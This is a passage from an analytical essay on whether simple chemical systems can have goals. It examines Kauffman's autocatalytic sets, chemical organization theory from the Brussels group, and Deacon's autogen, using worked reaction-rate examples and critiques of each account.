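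In 1997 Shneior Lifson pointed out that Kauffman's original argument kept p, the probability that a given molecule catalyzes a given reaction, fixed while increasing n, the maximum length of the molecules. Each molecule therefore had to catalyze an exponentially growing number of reactions, which Lifson thought invalidated the argument. Mossel and Steel (2004), in *Random biochemical networks*, proved that this number needs to grow only in proportion to n.

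The reason is fairly simple. There are roughly n times as many joining reactions as there are molecules. If each molecule catalyzes λn joining reactions on average, each reaction has about λ catalysts, and the chance that it has none is less than e^(−λ). A string of length s + 1 can form in s ways, one for each place where two pieces can meet, so a long string is very unlikely to lack a catalyzed route. Adding up the chances of failure over all the strings gives a probability of a RAF of at least

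1 − 2(2e^(−λ))² / (1 − 2e^(−λ))

provided that λ is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. For λ = 4 this is 0.997, however long the strings are allowed to get. The bound is also very cautious, because it guarantees a RAF that makes every molecule in the model. For a 50 percent chance at n = 20, it asks for nearly 33 catalyzed reactions per molecule, against the 1.475 that the simulations needed.

Lifson's objection does hold if the first reactions can't run without a catalyst. Mossel and Steel also considered sets in which every reaction must have a catalyst from the start, and the level of catalysis these sets require grows exponentially with n.

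Kim and Sönmez (2026), in *Can a self-sustaining chemical network emerge due to just a few catalysts?*, drop the assumption that a molecule is equally likely to catalyze any reaction, and let some molecules be far more active than others. If the differences are so extreme that the average activity is infinite, a RAF can become almost certain as n grows even while the general level of catalysis falls toward zero, because a few very active molecules provide most of the catalysis. They also show that Mossel and Steel's criteria can fail when the chance of catalysis depends on the reaction. The threshold therefore depends on how catalysis is distributed as well as on its overall level.

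### A steep rise without a jump

Kauffman compared the appearance of autocatalytic sets to a phase transition, like water freezing. But in a finite chemistry there is no exact level of catalysis at which the chance of a RAF leaps. Take r1 and r2 alone, and suppose that p1 and p2 each have probability p of catalyzing each reaction. If p1 catalyzes r1, then r1 is a RAF by itself. If not, there is still a RAF when p2 catalyzes r1 and at least one of the two molecules catalyzes r2. The total probability is

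P = p + (1 − p) · p · [1 − (1 − p)²]

which is 0.12 when p is 0.1, 0.26 when p is 0.2, and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The same reasoning works for any finite network. There are only so many ways to assign catalysts to reactions, and the probability of each is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. Adding up the assignments that contain a RAF gives a polynomial in p, and a polynomial has no jumps. The curve gets steeper as the network grows, but a true jump appears only in the limit of an infinite one. The leap between n = 12 and n = 13 occurs because n can only change by whole numbers.

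The smooth curve describes a large collection of possible chemistries, each of which either contains a RAF or doesn't, so it doesn't show that autocatalytic sets emerge by degrees. The sets can also be large when they first appear. Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2019) report in *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* that with p = 0.00001 and n = 13, the largest RAF has about 14,000 of the roughly 16,000 kinds of molecule. Even the irreducible RAFs average just over 4,000. In another model, where every molecule forms directly from food, a mixture needs about 50,000 kinds of molecule before a RAF is likely, but the RAF then has only about four on average. Whether the first sets were small enough to build up gradually therefore depends on the chemistry.

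### Sets in the laboratory and in *E. coli*

Chemists who choose the molecules themselves can make an autocatalytic set without needing thousands of them. In 1994 Sievers and von Kiedrowski made a set of two short DNA-like chains, each six units long. Each chain served as a template that lined up two three-unit pieces and helped them join into the other chain. Heating the mixture separated the new chain from its template, and both could then act as templates. Ten years later, Gonen Ashkenasy and colleagues built a larger set from peptides, which are short proteins. According to Hordijk, they started with 81 variants of a peptide that catalyzed its own formation and calculated how well each would catalyze the formation of the others. They narrowed these down to a network of 25, then made and tested nine that catalyze one another's formation. Other laboratories have made sets from RNA and from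 inorganic molybdenum compounds.

These experiments show that mutual catalysis works in real molecules, but not that it arises easily by chance, because the chemists picked the molecules and supplied fairly complicated food. The experiments also make it harder to accept Mossio and Bich's view that closure is very unlikely outside biology, since the two template chains each help to produce the other. However, the experimenter has to separate the chains, and the pieces can also join without a template, though more slowly.

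In 2015, Filipa Sousa and colleagues looked for RAFs in the metabolism of *E. coli*. A cell needs genes and ribosomes to make its enzymes, and neither is part of the metabolic network, so the researchers treated cofactors as the catalysts instead. Cofactors are small molecules or metal ions that many enzymes hold in place and that often carry out the chemistry. The researchers found RAFs in which just over 40 cofactors catalyze close to 1,800 reactions, and the largest RAF contains most of the network. This resembles Kim and Sönmez's model, where a few catalysts also drive many reactions, though the cofactors would work much more slowly without their enzymes. The result describes the pattern of reactions in a cell and does not show that a mixture of these cofactors and food would sustain itself.

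### What a diagram without rates leaves out

The definition of a RAF doesn't include amounts or reaction rates, so it isn't enough to determine whether a set would pass even the behavioral test of persistence.

To see how much this matters, put r1 and r2 in a stirred tank like the one used earlier for X. The inflow supplies f2 at a concentration of 3, there is so much f1 that its level hardly changes, and everything flows out at rate 1. If p1, p2 and f2 now stand for concentrations and a for the speed of r1, then, leaving out the rare uncatalyzed reactions,

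dp1/dt = a·p2·f2 − p1² − p1

dp2/dt = p1² − p2

Each molecule of p1 or p2 contains one f2, so the concentrations of f2, p1 and p2 soon add up to 3. When a = 2, the tank has an attractor at which all three equal 1. If we remove half the p1 and p2, they grow back to that level. If we remove 95 percent of both, the outflow carries away the rest before they can recover. When a = 1, the set dies out whatever amounts it starts with.

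Both tanks contain the same RAF, because the reactions and their catalysts are the same at both speeds. In the faster tank the RAF recovers from a moderate loss but not a severe one, and in the slower tank it can't last at all. Being a RAF is therefore not enough for even the weakest behavioral sense of a goal. Hordijk and colleagues make a similar point about the origin of life, for which they regard RAFs as necessary but not sufficient. *Tractable models of self-sustaining autocatalytic networks* (Steel and Hordijk, 2018) extends RAF theory to include reaction rates, and the theory of chemical organizations covers whether a network can replace what it uses up.

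### Runaway growth, exhausted food and errors

A more general objection is that autocatalysis is positive feedback, so an autocatalytic set would seem to be the opposite of a thermostat. It should grow explosively, use up its food and collapse, multiplying any mistakes along the way.

The objection is correct about growth when food is unlimited. If some device in the tank held f2 at 3 however quickly the reactions used it, then with a = 2 and p1 and p2 both at 1, the set would grow without limit. With an ordinary inflow, growth lowers f2, which slows r1 until production matches the outflow. The food doesn't run out either, because f2 levels off at 1, though it would run out in a sealed vessel.

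In 1986, Doyne Farmer, Kauffman and Norman Packard simulated larger networks with a steady inflow of food and an outflow of all molecules. They found that competition for resources limits growth, and that differences in efficiency can leave many kinds of molecule practically absent. In 1991, Bagley and Farmer found that a set could concentrate much of the available material in its own molecules, at levels far above equilibrium. They also warned that the outcome could be very sensitive to the network's structure and to individual reaction rates, which is a reason not to assume that autocatalytic sets are generally robust.

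Errors are harder to deal with. Real molecules take part in many unwanted reactions, which the biologist Eörs Szathmáry called the "plague of side reactions", and Mossel and Steel leave these out of their proof. Suppose p2 slowly turns into a useless by-product. In a flowing tank, the by-product builds up only until the outflow removes it as fast as it forms, so the error doesn't compound. But the reaction can still use up enough p2 to kill the set. A by-product that speeds up its own formation is worse, since it can compete for the food as a parasite. Researchers have studied this problem closely in RNA networks. In simulations by Bagley and colleagues, some new molecules died out, while others changed the set substantially and drove existing members to extinction.

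The replies therefore show that autocatalysis need not run away. But they rely on the food supply and the outflow rate to limit growth, and in the tank an experimenter controls both. In this respect the set is closer to the flame than to the bacterium, because it doesn't take in less when food is scarce or retain p2 when little is left.

### Kauffman's autonomous agent

Kauffman did not claim that mutual catalysis was enough for agency. In *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003), he starts from a bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient, which most people would describe as going to get food. He asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, and tentatively answers that an autonomous agent reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

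In a work cycle, a process that happens by itself drives one that would not, and the system then returns to where it started. In an idealized heat engine, hot gas expands and pushes a piston out. Something must then push the piston back in, compressing the gas. Something must also bring the cylinder into contact with the hot and cold reservoirs at the right moments. In a real engine, gears do this. Kauffman thinks science has no adequate theory of this sort of organization.

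He illustrates the definition with an imaginary chemical system. A six-unit strand of DNA joins two three-unit pieces into a copy of itself, a reaction that von Kiedrowski had achieved in 1986. Kauffman adds an engine:

1. Pyrophosphate, two phosphate groups bonded together, splits and releases energy. This drives the system to make more DNA copies than it would contain at equilibrium.
2. The single phosphates that result make the DNA strand a better catalyst, so copying speeds up.
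3. As pyrophosphate runs low, it stops inhibiting the catalyst that rebuilds it. Energy from light then rejoins the phosphates, and the cycle can start again.

Kauffman reports that he and his colleagues wrote equations for this system and that it behaved as he described. In the engine, unlike in a RAF, the changing levels of phosphate and pyrophosphate determine which reaction runs. The surplus DNA also stores energy, which he suggests the system could later use to correct errors, as cells do. Error correction would deal with side reactions better than relying on outflow, but nothing in the imaginary system corrects errors.

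A work cycle is not enough to give a system a goal. An engine has a work cycle, but its purpose belongs to whoever runs it. The DNA system's work goes into making more of the same system, but it makes copies when there are pieces and light, and it has no way of finding more of either. Kauffman acknowledges that his definition is useful or useless, not true or false, and that it gets from facts to values by stipulation. He argues that once we accept that the system acts on its own behalf, some things can be good or bad for it. But someone skeptical about chemical goals would question whether it acts on its own behalf, which is the same difficulty Bedau's account faces.

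With the philosopher Philip Clayton, Kauffman later proposed a longer list, in 2006. They thought these five conditions necessary for describing a living system as an agent, and probably sufficient together:

- It reproduces by autocatalysis.
- It performs work cycles.
- Boundaries separate the individuals that reproduce.
- It does work to build constraints, which channel energy into further work and further constraints.
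- It has evolved to choose and act in response to food or poison.

*E. coli* meets all five conditions, but the imaginary DNA system has no boundary and cannot respond to food or poison. The longer list fits ordinary ideas about agency much better, mainly because of the last condition. But that condition already describes behavior directed at getting some things and avoiding others, so the list can't explain how such behavior first arose. The list also requires a history of evolution, so a newly formed autocatalytic set could not meet it, however well the set coped with disturbance.

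## Chemical organizations: reaction networks that return to a steady state

The definition of an autocatalytic set does not require that the set be able to replace its molecules as fast as it uses them. Chemical organization theory adds this requirement. From 2020 to 2023, a group at the Center Leo Apostel in Brussels used the theory in a project on the origins of goal-directedness. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) give the project's central argument, which is that goal-directedness appears with the first networks that maintain themselves and strengthens as networks become able to withstand more disturbance.

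This places goals before cells and genes. According to Center Leo Apostel's project summary, *The Origins of Goal-directedness (ORIGO)*, the project starts this early because natural selection explains how living things got better at surviving, but not how survival became their goal.

### Closed and self-maintaining sets

In *Chemical organization theory*, Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio (2005) set out to describe systems in which reactions can create new kinds of molecule. They first consider which species are present, and only later their amounts. For any set of species, they consider every reaction whose reactants all belong to the set.

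- The set is closed if these reactions produce nothing outside it.
- It is semi-self-maintaining if they produce every species they consume.
- It is self-maintaining if they can all run together, at some combination of rates above zero, without a net loss of any species.

A chemical organization is a set that is both closed and self-maintaining. (The 2005 paper used "self-maintaining" for the weaker condition and "mass-maintaining" for the stronger one.)

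Busseniers and colleagues use the reactions 2a → b and b → a to show why the weaker condition, semi-self-maintenance, isn't enough. The set {a, b} meets this condition because each species is produced from the other. But eight molecules of a make only four of b, which turn back into four of a. These make two of b, then two of a, then one of b, and finally one a, which can't react alone.

No choice of rates can prevent this. If the first reaction runs at rate v₁ and the second at rate v₂, the amount of a changes at the rate v₂ − 2v₁ and the amount of b at the rate v₁ − v₂. The amount of a doesn't fall only if v₂ is at least 2v₁, and the amount of b doesn't fall only if v₂ is at most v₁. Both conditions hold only if neither reaction is running.

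The two conditions rule out most combinations of species. In one of Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio's examples, four species form 16 possible sets. Nine of these are closed, and only six of those nine are organizations.

### Why a fixed point needs an organization, but not the reverse

A fixed point is a combination of amounts that stays constant even if reactions are still running. The theory's main theorem is that the species present at any fixed point form an organization. The set must be closed, because if its species could react to make an absent species, that species would appear and the amounts would change. The set is also self-maintaining, because no species has a net loss at the fixed point's reaction rates.

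The converse fails because self-maintenance requires only that suitable rates exist, and the actual rates may never match them. For example, Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio treat inflow and outflow as reactions. In the tank where p1 and p2 help make each other, the food, p1 and p2 then form an organization, because a large enough inflow and a fast enough r1 would cover all the losses. Both versions of the tank have this same organization, but p1 and p2 can last only in the one with the faster r1.

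Veloz and Bassi (2026) point out in *Synergy and Complementarity* that an organization can also have more than one fixed point. The faster tank has a second, unstable fixed point, with p1 at about 0.22 and p2 at about 0.05. The set dies out if it starts with slightly less of both molecules and grows to the stable state if it starts with slightly more. Heylighen, Beigi and Veloz (2024) describe organizations as attractors of a network's dynamics in *Chemical Organization Theory as a General Modeling Framework for Self-Sustaining Systems*, which is a stronger claim than the theorem establishes.

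The definition also covers sets in which nothing reacts. Argon in a sealed flask is an organization because it makes nothing new and uses nothing up. According to the project's summary, fragile organizations collapse into "non-reactive" ones like this. But the summary also includes the claim that all organizations are goal-directed at self-maintenance from the moment they exist, which, read literally, means that the argon has a goal.

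### How organizations relate to autocatalytic sets

*Autocatalytic sets and chemical organizations* (Hordijk, Steel and Dittrich, 2018) compares the two ways of defining a self-sustaining network. A RAF is closed if it includes every reaction whose reactants and at least one catalyst are in the food or among the RAF's own products. Every closed RAF is an organization as long as food keeps flowing in. Because a RAF builds all its molecules from food, we can list its reactions so that each consumes only food and the products of earlier ones. If the earlier reactions run much faster than the later ones, every product forms faster than the network consumes it.

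An organization need not be a RAF, because it doesn't need catalysts. The reactions a → b and b → a are enough.

This overlap weakens one of the Brussels group's arguments. Busseniers and colleagues reject autocatalytic sets as a starting point because of runaway growth, exhausted food and accumulating errors. But a closed RAF with a food supply is an organization in their sense, so some organizations must have these problems too.

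Organization theory does describe internal cooperation in more detail. Veloz and Bassi divide networks into small closed sets, each of which grows from the reactants of a single reaction. Two such sets have synergy if together they can run a reaction that neither can run alone. They are complementary if one makes a species that the other consumes but doesn't produce. In 438 biological networks, the number of these small sets grew more slowly than the number of reactions, and a smaller share of the possible pairs cooperated in the larger networks. Because Veloz and Bassi use the semi-self-maintaining condition to make the calculation manageable, their counts can show which parts could depend on each other, but not whether the cooperation would keep up with losses at real rates.

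### Three small networks

Busseniers and colleagues argue from very simple examples in which a reaction's rate is a constant k times the amounts of its reactants.

In the first example, a flows in at a constant rate k₁ and decays at the rate k₂a:

da/dt = k₁ − k₂a

When a is below k₁/k₂, inflow exceeds decay and a rises. When a is above k₁/k₂, decay exceeds inflow and a falls. So a settles at k₁/k₂ from any starting amount. If k₁ is 6 and k₂ is 2, a settles at 3, and doubling the inflow moves the steady state to 6. If the inflow stops, a falls to zero, and if the decay stops, a grows without limit.

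The second example starts with a cycle in which a turns into b at the rate k₁a and b turns back into a at the rate k₂b. The total a + b never changes, but the ratio b/a settles at k₁/k₂. The cycle also controls a third species, x. The reaction b → b + x makes x without using up b, and a + x → a destroys x without using up a. So

dx/dt = k₄b − k₃ax

and x settles where the two terms are equal, at

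x = k₄b / (k₃a) = k₁k₄ / (k₂k₃)

The amounts of a and b cancel out, leaving only the rate constants. With k₁ = 2, k₂ = 1, k₃ = 1 and k₄ = 3, x settles at 6 whatever the total:

| a + b | a | b | Steady value of x | Time for x to get halfway to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 0.07 |

The times apply when a and b have already settled. With ten times as much of both, x reaches the same steady value ten times faster. Doubling k₁ changes the steady value to 12.

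This is quite good regulation for so few reactions. But a and b would keep turning into each other just as well without x, so a self-maintenance account would give x no function, even though x is the best-regulated thing in the network.

In the third example, a makes more of itself with the help of a catalyst c, by a + c → 2a + c, and also decays:

da/dt = (k₁c − k₂)a

The outcome depends on whether c is above or below k₂/k₁, which is 2 if k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 2. In that case, a grows without limit when c is above 2 and dies out when c is below 2. When c is exactly 2, a stays at whatever amount it has, so if we remove half of it, the loss is permanent. No value of c gives a stable amount of a above zero. Busseniers and colleagues say that the network is not self-maintaining when c is too low, but it always meets their formal definition of self-maintaining, because faster production of a would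 make up for the decay.

The threshold matters when c is temporarily scarce. Suppose c falls to 1 and the vessel contains 1,000 molecules of a. The equation gives a = 1000e^(−t), which reaches about one molecule at t = 7. If c recovers soon enough, a can grow back, but once the last molecule of a is gone, more c won't bring it back. The network does nothing to prevent this, since a neither makes c nor responds to a shortage of it. In Di Paolo's terms, the network has a limit to what it can survive but no adaptivity.

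### Perturbations, actions and goals

Busseniers and colleagues define a perturbation as any influence on the system, an action as the system's reaction to it, and a goal as whatever stays stable enough to recognize throughout. Each can concern the system's state, processes or structure.

| | Perturbation | Action | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State | The amounts change, as when someone adds more a | Reactions change the amounts | Particular amounts, such as a = k₁/k₂ |
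| Process | The rates change, as when the temperature rises | Regulation speeds up or slows down reactions | A pattern of behavior, such as a stable ratio |
| Structure | Species or reactions appear or disappear | The system gains or loses a kind of reaction | A network that persists while its amounts and rates change |

The advantage of this scheme is that a goal need not be a single state. The main example in *Goals as Emergent Autopoietic Processes* (Veloz, 2021) is life, since an organism stays alive through continual change. Veloz identifies goal-directed behavior with the feedback that keeps such processes going. But organization theory usually ignores where molecules are. An organization is a list of species, so two flasks containing the same species contain the same organization, and the list doesn't pick out an individual that might have the goal.

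The scheme also makes goals too easy to find. The a–b cycle returns to the same ratio after a change in amounts. After a change in rates, it settles at a different ratio but keeps the same total. Busseniers and colleagues also point out that the two reactions always end up running at equal rates, but this is true by definition of a two-reaction cycle at steady state. The total stays constant only because neither reaction can change it. If someone removes some b, nothing restores the total, whereas a thermostat acts to correct the temperature.

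They also suggest treating each species as having the goal of remaining present. Reactions that consume the species are then perturbations, and reactions that produce it are actions. In the first network, this makes the inflow an action of species *a*, although *a* has no influence over it.

### Goals as attractors far from equilibrium

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes a stricter definition of a goal as an attractor of a far-from-equilibrium system. This definition accounts for both persistence and plasticity, as long as disturbances don't push the system out of the attractor's basin.

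The definition excludes the pendulum, because a pendulum at rest needs no flow of energy to stay there. It also excludes the a–b cycle if the cycle is an ordinary reversible reaction in a sealed vessel, since its stable ratio is then a chemical equilibrium. Busseniers and colleagues write that goal-directed systems must keep using energy to reach and maintain their end states. But organization theory doesn't include energy, so we can't tell from the equations alone whether a system meets this requirement.

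Being far from equilibrium may still not be enough to make a system goal-directed. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that such dynamics are not teleological in themselves. Under Heylighen's definition, a candle flame has a goal as long as it burns steadily. This is consistent with the group's belief that goals appeared early, but the definition leaves unexplained most of the difference between a flame and a bacterium, which the group attributes to resilience.

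### Simulating resilience

In *Modeling Autopoiesis and Cognition with Reaction Networks*, Heylighen and Busseniers (2022) argue that organizations form readily but need resilience to survive in a changing environment. Center Leo Apostel's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of the project for general readers, goes further and counts only resilient organizations as effectively goal-directed. It excludes convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, because a slightly smaller temperature difference can destroy them. The two claims are compatible only if every organization is directed at maintaining itself but fragile ones are bad at it.

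To study resilience, the group generated organizations by computer and perturbed them by adding or removing species and reactions. They then recorded whether each organization survived, collapsed or turned into another, and used three measures:

- Local resilience is how well an organization resists perturbations in the short term.
- Global resilience is the number of other organizations that turn into it when perturbed.
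- Collective resilience is the tendency of a group of organizations to turn into one another in cycles.

Veloz, Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Analytic Framework for System Resilience Based on Reaction Networks*, also simulated a farm that produces milk, eggs and grain. They perturbed its amounts, rates and structure, and divided the network into modules with independent dynamics. This let them work out how a perturbation affected the farm and how far the farm could compensate.

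The researchers report that organizations appeared in sufficiently large and complex networks, that those with larger basins were more resilient, and that a group of organizations could be more resilient than its members. They have not yet found how large or complex a network must be, or how large a basin is enough. The link between basin size and resilience is almost true by definition, at least for changes in amounts, because a basin consists of the states from which a system returns.

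A more serious problem with the measure of global resilience is that it gives an inert mixture a high score if many organizations collapse into it. A high score could therefore indicate either a robust living network or a dead one. The measure needs to exclude inert organizations, or at least score them separately.

The same problem affects the group's most interesting hypothesis, that repeated perturbations knock a network out of small basins until it settles in a large one, where further perturbations have less effect. Resilience could then increase without reproduction, so the first steps toward goals wouldn't need heritability. But the process favors any state that is hard to leave, which may include a dead mixture.

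*Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry* (2024) provides independent evidence from AlChemy, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are short computer expressions that act on one another when they collide. The researchers took four self-maintaining collections of expressions and either added ten random expressions or changed only the order of the collisions. They compared each run with the original and with its own state 500 collisions earlier. Stability varied widely over time and in response to perturbations. Changing the collision order is a useful control because some of a perturbation's apparent effect may be chance. The variation is a good reason not to assume that being an organization makes a network resilient.

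Based on their examples, Busseniers and colleagues hypothesized that closed, self-maintaining networks of mutually influencing species generally remain self-maintaining after changes in amounts or rates, provided that having more of a reactant never slows its reaction. If remaining self-maintaining means that the species persist, the tank with p1 and p2 is a counterexample. It meets all these conditions, yet both molecules can disappear after a severe loss or when r1 slows down.

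### Does anything with a steady supply have a goal?

The first network describes any substance that arrives at a steady rate and decays in proportion to its amount, such as carbon-14. Cosmic rays make carbon-14 in the atmosphere at a fairly steady rate, and half of any given amount decays in about 5,700 years, so the total on Earth tends toward a level at which production and decay balance. Carbon-14 also meets the condition of being far from equilibrium, because it would disappear without cosmic rays, so it has a goal if such an attractor counts as one.

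Busseniers and colleagues distinguish a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, from a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind to reach the place its crew chose. This distinction could exclude carbon-14 from counting as goal-directed, since it is much more like the leaf. However, their formal definitions don't include the distinction, and they describe the fixed point of the first network as a goal.

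The best reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that carbon-14 has almost none. Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution of life*, take this approach to flames and convection cells, which they regard as self-maintaining but much less resilient than organisms. They describe how a network can become more resilient by counteracting changes through negative feedback, building up reserves, or making the same resource by more than one route. Later it can use catalysts to deal with particular perturbations, and molecules such as DNA to produce those catalysts when needed. Each step is small enough to arise gradually through chemistry, without purpose suddenly appearing at any point.

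But whether carbon-14 ranks low depends on how we measure resilience. If we measure it by recovery from changes in amount, carbon-14 does better than a bacterium. Even if someone removed all of it, cosmic rays would restore the usual level, whereas a bacterium that lost all its enzymes couldn't recover. The bacterium does better if we interrupt the supply. Without cosmic rays, carbon-14 gradually disappears, but a bacterium that runs out of food can swim and perhaps find more.

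One could combine the two kinds of perturbation in a single score, but organization theory has no rule for weighting them. It seems right to give the interrupted supply more weight, because the system's own activity can help there. But then resilience alone no longer distinguishes the bacterium, since part of the difference is that its recovery depends on what it does.

A better test would measure how much of the recovery depends on the system itself. For carbon-14, none of it does, because new atoms form at the same rate whether or not any are already there. In the stirred tank where X makes more X, all of the recovery depends on the system, since no X can form without some X. By this standard, even simple autocatalysis has more claim to a goal than the first network. The Brussels account for general readers comes close to this test when it requires a system to "act to reach its goal". But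 X doesn't change its behavior when conditions change, so the test identifies self-maintenance better than it identifies action.

### Networks that make new constraints

In all these examples, the modeler decides which reactions are possible, and that choice can determine whether a network recovers from a loss. Busseniers and colleagues' last example starts with the a–b cycle, in which the total stays wherever a perturbation leaves it. They then add two reactions, x + a → x and y → y + a, so that x destroys a and y makes it, while x and y themselves stay unchanged. Now a returns to k₄y/(k₃x), where k₃ and k₄ are the constants for destroying and making a, and b returns to k₁/k₂ times that amount.

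Both x and y are constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because they channel reactions while remaining unchanged. But the modeler added them, and nothing in the network makes or repairs them. The model is good evidence that extra constraints can give a network a new steady state, but not that a network can acquire such constraints by itself.

Later work led by Busseniers (2026) addresses this gap by using organization theory to extend closure of constraints to networks whose constraints affect which new constraints they produce. Such a system can change its own organization as well as preserve it, so it may have several goals that change over time and need coordinating. The earlier kind of goal-directed system is then a special case in which the organization stays fixed.

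This is a more promising way to explain how a network could acquire different goals than looking only for larger basins. But it also makes it harder to say when a network has kept its goal. If the a–b cycle made its own x and y, it would gain a new steady state. A later change in x could move that steady state, and we could not tell from the equations alone whether the network had failed to keep its old goal or had acquired a new one.

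## The autogen: two self-limiting processes that preserve each other

In the last of the Brussels group's examples, the modeler had to add the constraints that gave the network a new steady state. Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described an imaginary molecular system that makes its own constraints. It combines two ordinary chemical processes, each of which would soon run down if it occurred alone. He first called the system an autocell and later an autogen, and he and his colleagues argue that nothing simpler could have a goal.

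### Terminal and target-directed processes

Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, begin with processes that have an end state but no goal. A thrown ball falls to the ground, sugar spreads evenly through tea, and frozen food left on a counter warms to room temperature. They call such processes terminal. Each runs in one direction until no further change of that kind is possible, and outside conditions determine where it stops.

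A target-directed process stops at a value determined by conditions inside the system. The process also requires work to produce a change that would not otherwise have happened, or not at the same rate. For example, putting on a coat slows the loss of body heat, and stirring tea dissolves the sugar faster than it would dissolve on its own.

This distinction excludes the marble in the bowl, which is a terminal process. However, these examples of target-directed processes are all human actions, and nobody doubts that people have goals. Deacon and García-Valdecasas still have to show that a chemical process can be target-directed without any people involved.

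Self-organizing processes also count as terminal in this account, although they seem like good candidates for goal-directedness. Convection cells, for example, carry heat upward faster than still liquid does. This reduces the temperature difference that drives them, so they last only while something keeps restoring it. Their form depends on the heating and the properties of the liquid. They can spread to neighboring liquid but can't make separate copies of themselves. This standard is stricter than Heylighen's, because a steady state far from equilibrium is not enough to meet it.

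### How the autogen works

A simple virus is a protein shell with genes inside. The shell proteins fit together without help, much as molecules join a growing crystal, but the virus needs a living cell to make them. The autogen replaces the genes with two catalysts, A and B, that make the shell molecules without a cell.

1. A speeds up the production of B from raw materials, or substrates, in the surrounding solution, and B speeds up the production of A. Both multiply.
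2. One of these reactions also releases a by-product whose molecules can assemble into a closed shell.
3. The by-product is most concentrated where catalysis is fastest. Shells therefore tend to form there, and they trap some A and B as they close.
4. The closed shell keeps out fresh substrate, so the reactions inside soon stop. It also keeps A and B together.
5. Eventually a collision breaks the shell. If there is substrate nearby, A and B start reacting again and produce enough by-product to rebuild it. If the contents have spread out, two or more shells may form instead of one.

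Without the shell, the catalysts are in much the same position as the Brussels group's third network, which dies out when its catalyst is too scarce. Suppose A and B are equally common in some small region, with x molecules of each. Let s be the concentration of substrate, k the strength of the catalysis and d the rate at which molecules drift away. Then

dx/dt = (k·s − d)x

The difference is that A and B cause the shortage themselves by using up substrate as they multiply. Once k·s falls below d, they drift apart faster than they replace themselves. A shell that closes before then reduces d almost to zero and stops the reaction while some substrate remains outside.

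Shell growth can also stall, because the shell removes by-product from the solution around it until molecules detach as often as they attach. This could leave the shell unfinished, but catalysis keeps supplying by-product until the shell closes.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that each process provides the conditions the other needs and keeps it from running down irreversibly. The shell does this by restraining catalysis, whereas catalysis mostly supplies molecules for the shell. Deacon and García-Valdecasas also list a closed shell among the terminal states of assembly, since a finished polyhedron has no room for more molecules. The autogen's resting state is therefore terminal for assembly. An empty shell would have reached the same state, but the autogen's shell contains what is needed to build another.

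### The preserved relation as the end

In *The transition from constraint to regulation at the origin of life*, Deacon, Srivastava and Bacigalupi identify the autogen's "set point" with its closed, inert form. Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude, more abstractly, that the autogen's end is to preserve the relation in which each process supports and limits the other. This relation continues even though each repair can bring in new molecules, and quite different substances could in principle play the same roles.

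The closed shell already holds molecules that can make more of one another and of the shell. If the shell breaks, this arrangement makes a similar one likely to form, so no future state has to act on the present. Deacon and García-Valdecasas compare this to a person's intention.

Deacon and colleagues contrast the autogen with Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone. The geyser erupts on a regular schedule because heat and pressure build up and then discharge, a cycle that resembles feedback. But the eruptions gradually wear away the rock channels that make them possible. An autogen, in contrast, restores its own ability to rebuild when it rebuilds its shell.

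If this relation is a goal, it is causally effective. Suppose we replace the by-product with one that can't assemble and leave the solution unchanged. After the next break, A and B multiply for a while and then disperse.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, think this is not enough. They require that goal-directed behavior differ measurably from behavior without a goal, and that the difference not depend on physical processes that are already fully explained. The autogen fails this test because chemistry explains everything it does. They propose instead that goals show up in the body as extra unpredictability, though they call this idea speculative.

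This requirement seems too strong. It would rule out any account on which a goal is a way of organizing matter, because on such an account a description of the organization already covers everything the goal does. Removing the goal would still make a measurable difference, because it would mean changing the organization. The criticism works better against García-Valdecasas's claim that teleology is a distinctive kind of natural cause, since nothing in the autogen requires a new kind of cause.

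### Three charges against the rival accounts

García-Valdecasas proposes the autogen as a replacement for autopoiesis and for the organizational account based on closure of constraints. He first objects that ordinary autocatalysis meets the definition of autopoiesis. An autocatalytic set produces its own components and recovers from some disturbances, but it only makes more molecules of each kind. The "set" is only a label that chemists apply to these molecules, so there is nothing for the sake of which the reactions occur.

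Maturana and Varela had already denied that autocatalysis was autopoietic, because the reactions don't produce the container that determines where they happen. García-Valdecasas replies that Varela defined life by its processes and not its materials, so it is arbitrary to insist on a physical boundary. This reply makes his own side harder to defend, because if a boundary is only a material detail, it is hard to see why adding a shell should turn autocatalysis into something with a goal. He could say that the shell matters because it stops the reaction, but then a self-made boundary is part of the organization after all. The charge is stronger against the organizational account, since two catalysts that make each other come close to closure without any boundary.

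His second objection is that neither account identifies a beneficiary, an individual whose good the activity serves. Like Bedau, he thinks teleology requires one. Circulation and heart attacks both depend on hearts, but only circulation benefits the animal. He also doubts that a circle of constraints amounts to an individual, and argues that some higher-order constraint must hold the circle together.

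Moreno and Mossio's work contains an answer to this. They suggest that closure defines a biological individual, which would make the closed organization itself the beneficiary. They also consider terms such as "significance" too human for the purpose, and ground norms in what a system must do to keep existing. García-Valdecasas objects that they assume an orientation toward the system's good without deriving it.

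But his own derivation is very similar. When he considers whether his theory is circular, he defines the self as the physical configuration that maintains the dispositions to self-repair and self-regulation. If that is enough to identify a beneficiary, it's not clear why closure isn't. The autogen's higher-order constraint is the mutual dependence of the catalysts and the shell, not a separate part, and over a full cycle this dependence looks very much like closure.

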